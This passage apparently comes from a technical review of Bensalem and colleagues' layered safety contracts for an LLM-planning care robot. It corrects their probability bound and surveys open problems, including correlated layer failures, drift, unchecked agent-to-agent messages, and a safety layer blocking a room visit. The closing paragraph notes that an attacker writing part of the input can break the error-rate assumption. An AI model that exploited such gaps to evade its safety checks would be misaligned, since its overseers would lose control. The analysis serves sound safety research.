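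If the layers' guarantees hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the system is safe with probability at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2, whether or not the layers' failures are independent. Three layers at 99% each therefore give at least 97%. A robot that carries out 100 plans a day could still average three unsafe ones a day.

Bensalem and colleagues also give a second lower bound on safety, but it is wrong because it adds the probabilities of joint failure for all three pairs of layers. That sum gives an upper bound, and adding only two of the pairs, whichever two, gives a valid lower bound. Suppose one language model serves all three layers and they always fail together, 1% of the time. The true probability of safety is 99%, but the formula gives 97% + 3 × 1% = 100%. Adding only two pairs gives 99%. The error matters most when the layers share a model. Bensalem and colleagues list that case as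 an open problem and expect it only to make their bounds too cautious.

They discuss three further problems that they have not solved:

- Each step of an agent depends on the earlier ones, so standard statistics for independent samples do not apply. As with the bound on retries, combining the probabilities does not require independence, but estimating them is harder without it.
- The surroundings and the model's behavior drift. In an ordinary contract, a violated assumption leaves no guarantee at all. Bensalem and colleagues propose contracts that weaken in proportion to the violation. These need a way to measure how far a situation is from the assumed one, which exists for speeds and times but not yet for the meaning of a plan.
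- The first layer checks instructions from one human and does not cover messages from other agents, which may mislead an agent without containing a forbidden instruction.

These contracts also cover only safety, and Bensalem and colleagues concede that a layer that is cautious enough could block every action. In their example, a caregiver tells the robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00. A clinical procedure is under way in Room 15, so the second layer blocks that visit. The robot has behaved correctly, but the resident of Room 15 goes without a visit unless a person takes over.

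The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different rules. A measured error rate is needed only for rules that no gate can check, such as the rule that a plan must reflect what a caregiver meant. That rate is an assumption about the model, the users and the environment, even when it appears in a safety claim. An attacker who writes part of the input can invalidate it. The assumption should therefore have its own name and theorem, and the proof of the workspace rule should not depend on it.
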